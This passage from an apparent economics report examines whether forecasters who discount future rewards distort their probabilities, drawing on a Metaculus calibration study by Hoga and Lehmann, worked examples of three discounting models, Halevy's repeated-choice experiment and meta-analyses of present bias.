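The organiser can prevent this by counting the score only at the deadline. Hoga and Lehmann also recommend this for most forecasting, but warn that forecasters may stop caring about their scores if the deadline is very far away. They consider it less practical to raise later rewards to offset the discounting, since the organiser would have to know each forecaster's discount rate.

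### Forecasts on Metaculus

Hoga and Lehmann tested their theory on data from Metaculus, an online platform where people forecast mainly for reputation. Metaculus awards points based on the logarithmic score soon after a question's outcome is known. Some questions have a fixed date, such as whether Republicans would control the US Senate after the 2022 election. Others can resolve early, such as whether Ukraine would cut the land route between Russia and Crimea before 2024. That question could resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. If forecasters discount their points, they should report probabilities that are too high on such questions.

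Hoga and Lehmann classified 2,005 yes-or-no questions by hand, using data up to August 2024. Of these, 775 had a fixed date and 798 could resolve early only if the event happened. They excluded questions whose deadline had not yet passed, because the only ones with a known outcome would be those where the event had happened early.

Nobody can observe what forecasters believe, so the evidence comes from calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match the share of events that happen. When forecasters said 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on questions with a fixed date and 17.1% of the time on questions that could resolve early.

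Different people might choose different kinds of questions, so Hoga and Lehmann compared each person's forecasts on one kind with the same person's forecasts on the other. They used the 202 people who had made at least 80 forecasts on at least 40 questions for each kind. For each person and each kind of question, they fitted a straight line relating how often events happened to the probabilities the person had stated. The topics also differed, since 25.3% of the forecasts on fixed-date questions were about elections, compared with 2.8% of the others. They therefore gave more weight to forecasts on topics that were rare for that kind of question.

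On average, the slope of the line was 0.129 lower for questions that could resolve early (standard error 0.012), and 0.131 lower without the weighting for topics. The first two columns of forecasts below come from the fitted lines. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how many times higher the stated odds are when early resolution is possible.

| How often the events happen | Forecast, fixed date | Forecast, early resolution possible | Ratio of odds |
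|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.1% | 15.1% | 1.08 |
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% | 1.17 |
| 50% | 51.6% | 57.7% | 1.28 |
| 70% | 70.4% | 79.1% | 1.59 |

The gap is clear, but discounting may not be the cause. The study is observational, and Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that they can't distinguish an effect of preferences from a cognitive bias that affects the same questions. For example, people may overestimate how much will happen before a deadline.

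Hoga and Lehmann think this unlikely because of another 197 questions, which could resolve early only if the event became impossible. An example is whether Germany would win the 2018 football World Cup. Forecasts on these questions tended to be too low compared with those on fixed-date questions, as discounting predicts, though the pattern was less clear and most of the questions were about sport. This is a good argument against a general tendency to overestimate the probability of whatever the question asks about, but a weaker one against a mistake about timing. Someone who expects things to happen too soon would also expect Germany to be knocked out too soon.

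Discounting alone can't easily explain the size of the gap. Under both the logarithmic and quadratic scores, a discounting forecaster multiplies her odds by the relative value of a point when the event happens. According to the last column, a point would have to be worth 17% more to her for events that happen 30% of the time, and 59% more for events that happen 70% of the time. If early resolution brings her points forward by 227 days, which is how far ahead the average forecast looked, these figures imply discount rates of about 28% and 110% a year. Likely events also tend to happen sooner, but if an event has the same chance of happening every day, this explains only a small part of the difference between the two rates. The straight lines may also fit badly at high probabilities, since they imply an impossible forecast of 100.4% for events that happen 90% of the time.

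If forecasters discount, their first forecast on a question should be more distorted than their last, because the deadline is further away. The difference in slope is 0.124 using only first forecasts and 0.115 using only last forecasts. This is the predicted direction, but the two estimates differ by less than the standard error of either. Hoga and Lehmann did not estimate a discount rate or test whether it is constant.

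### Distorted reports and broken plans

Hoga and Lehmann call these forecasters "present-biased", by which they mean that the forecasters prefer an earlier payoff to a later one of the same size. They note that economists usually use the term more narrowly. A geometric forecaster is present-biased in Hoga and Lehmann's sense but never reverses a preference, so their results are not evidence of time inconsistency.

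Suppose a question about whether an event will happen is open for three weeks. In week 0, a forecaster plans what she will report in week 1 if the event hasn't happened by then. She knows she will then assign probability 0.2 to it happening in week 2, 0.3 to it happening in week 3, and 0.5 to it not happening at all. She gets her score in week 2 if the event happens then, and in week 3 otherwise. Her best report depends only on how much more she values a point in week 2 than a point in week 3.

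| Discounting | Relative value of a week-2 point, seen from week 0 | Planned report | Relative value, seen from week 1 | Actual report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, $\delta=2/3$ | 1.50 | 0.545 | 1.50 | 0.545 |
| Hyperbolic, $\kappa=1$ | 1.33 | 0.531 | 1.50 | 0.545 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, $b=2/3$, $\delta=1$ | 1.00 | 0.500 | 1.50 | 0.545 |

The geometric forecaster plans to misreport and does so, because the ratios between her weights stay the same from week to week. The hyperbolic forecaster makes a larger misreport than she planned. The quasi-hyperbolic forecaster plans to be honest but then misreports, because the extra reduction no longer applies to the week-2 payment once that payment is next.

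All three report 0.545 in week 1, so nobody could use those reports to tell them apart. The Metaculus data include the forecasters' updates but not their plans. A researcher could ask forecasters what they would report a month later if the event still hadn't happened, then compare the answers with their later reports. News would move some of those reports, but an honest forecaster can't predict in which direction. If reports ended up higher than planned across many forecasters and unrelated questions, hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic discounting would be a possible explanation. Hoga and Lehmann write that they know of no other work on time preferences in forecasts.

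### The same choice on two dates

Halevy made this comparison with money instead of forecasts. He asked economics students at the University of British Columbia to choose between \$100 on one date and an amount from \$99 to \$110 a week later. The lowest later amount a student would accept measured her impatience. In week 0 the students chose between payments in weeks 4 and 5. In week 4, when the first payment would be immediate, they chose again without seeing their earlier answers. Each decision was equally likely to count, so the students had a reason to take both seriously.

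Of the 117 students in the main experiment, 48% gave exactly the same answer both times, and 60% gave answers that differed by no more than a dollar. Halevy repeated the experiment with 59 students who weren't told in advance that they would choose again, and the corresponding figures were 42% and 56%.

Among the 61 students in the main experiment who changed their answer, 37 became less patient when the payment was immediate and 24 became more patient. Halevy couldn't rule out that the two directions were equally common. Of the 37 who became less patient, 18 chose every immediate payment on at least one list, perhaps because they were short of cash.

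He also asked the students in week 0 to choose between \$100 immediately and a different amount a week later. Many studies infer time inconsistency from same-day answers like these, but that method would have misclassified 40 of the 117 students. Of these, 25 gave equally patient answers for both pairs of dates in week 0 but changed their choices in week 4. The other 15 were not equally patient in week 0 but kept to their choices.

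### How strong present bias is

Economists have estimated the extra reduction $b$, usually written $\beta$, many times. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combines 86 studies and corrects for selective reporting. Its average estimate is 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). People are least present-biased about money, more so about work effort, and most so about things they consume.

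The estimates behind these averages vary widely. In an earlier version of the analysis, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (2021), 57% of the estimates for money were significantly below 1, 36% showed no significant bias, and 7% showed a bias towards the future. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) reviewed 220 estimates from experiments in which people divide a sum between two dates. It also found that people are present-biased on average, and that the type of reward accounts for more of the variation than anything else.

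Present bias depends heavily on what counts as "immediate". *How Soon is Now?* reports an experiment in Kenya that paid 494 participants by mobile phone. The estimates of $b$ were between 0.902 and 0.924 when the money arrived straight after the session, but the experimenters found no present bias when same-day payments arrived at the close of business. A forecaster whose next selection is a week away may therefore not treat it as immediate. She would then choose like a geometric forecaster, as Dana did when she had to report one round early.

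Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made when the work was about to start. Present bias was far stronger when the consequence of a choice was certain. A forecaster's report usually changes only her chance of selection, so estimates based on guaranteed rewards may overstate her present bias.

Even if these averages apply to forecasters, present bias of this size is too weak to produce the reversals in most of the earlier examples. With no other discounting, present-biased Dana abandoned her plan to report honestly only if $b$ was below 0.5. If she also has an ordinary discount factor $\delta$, she plans to be honest if $\delta$ is above 0.5, and then gambles if $b\delta$ is below 0.5. For both to happen, $\delta$ must be between 0.50 and about 0.53 at the average for money, $b=0.938$, or between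 0.50 and about 0.67 at the average for other rewards, $b=0.75$. She would have to discount a selection by at least a third for each round of waiting, which is a very high rate if rounds are a week apart.
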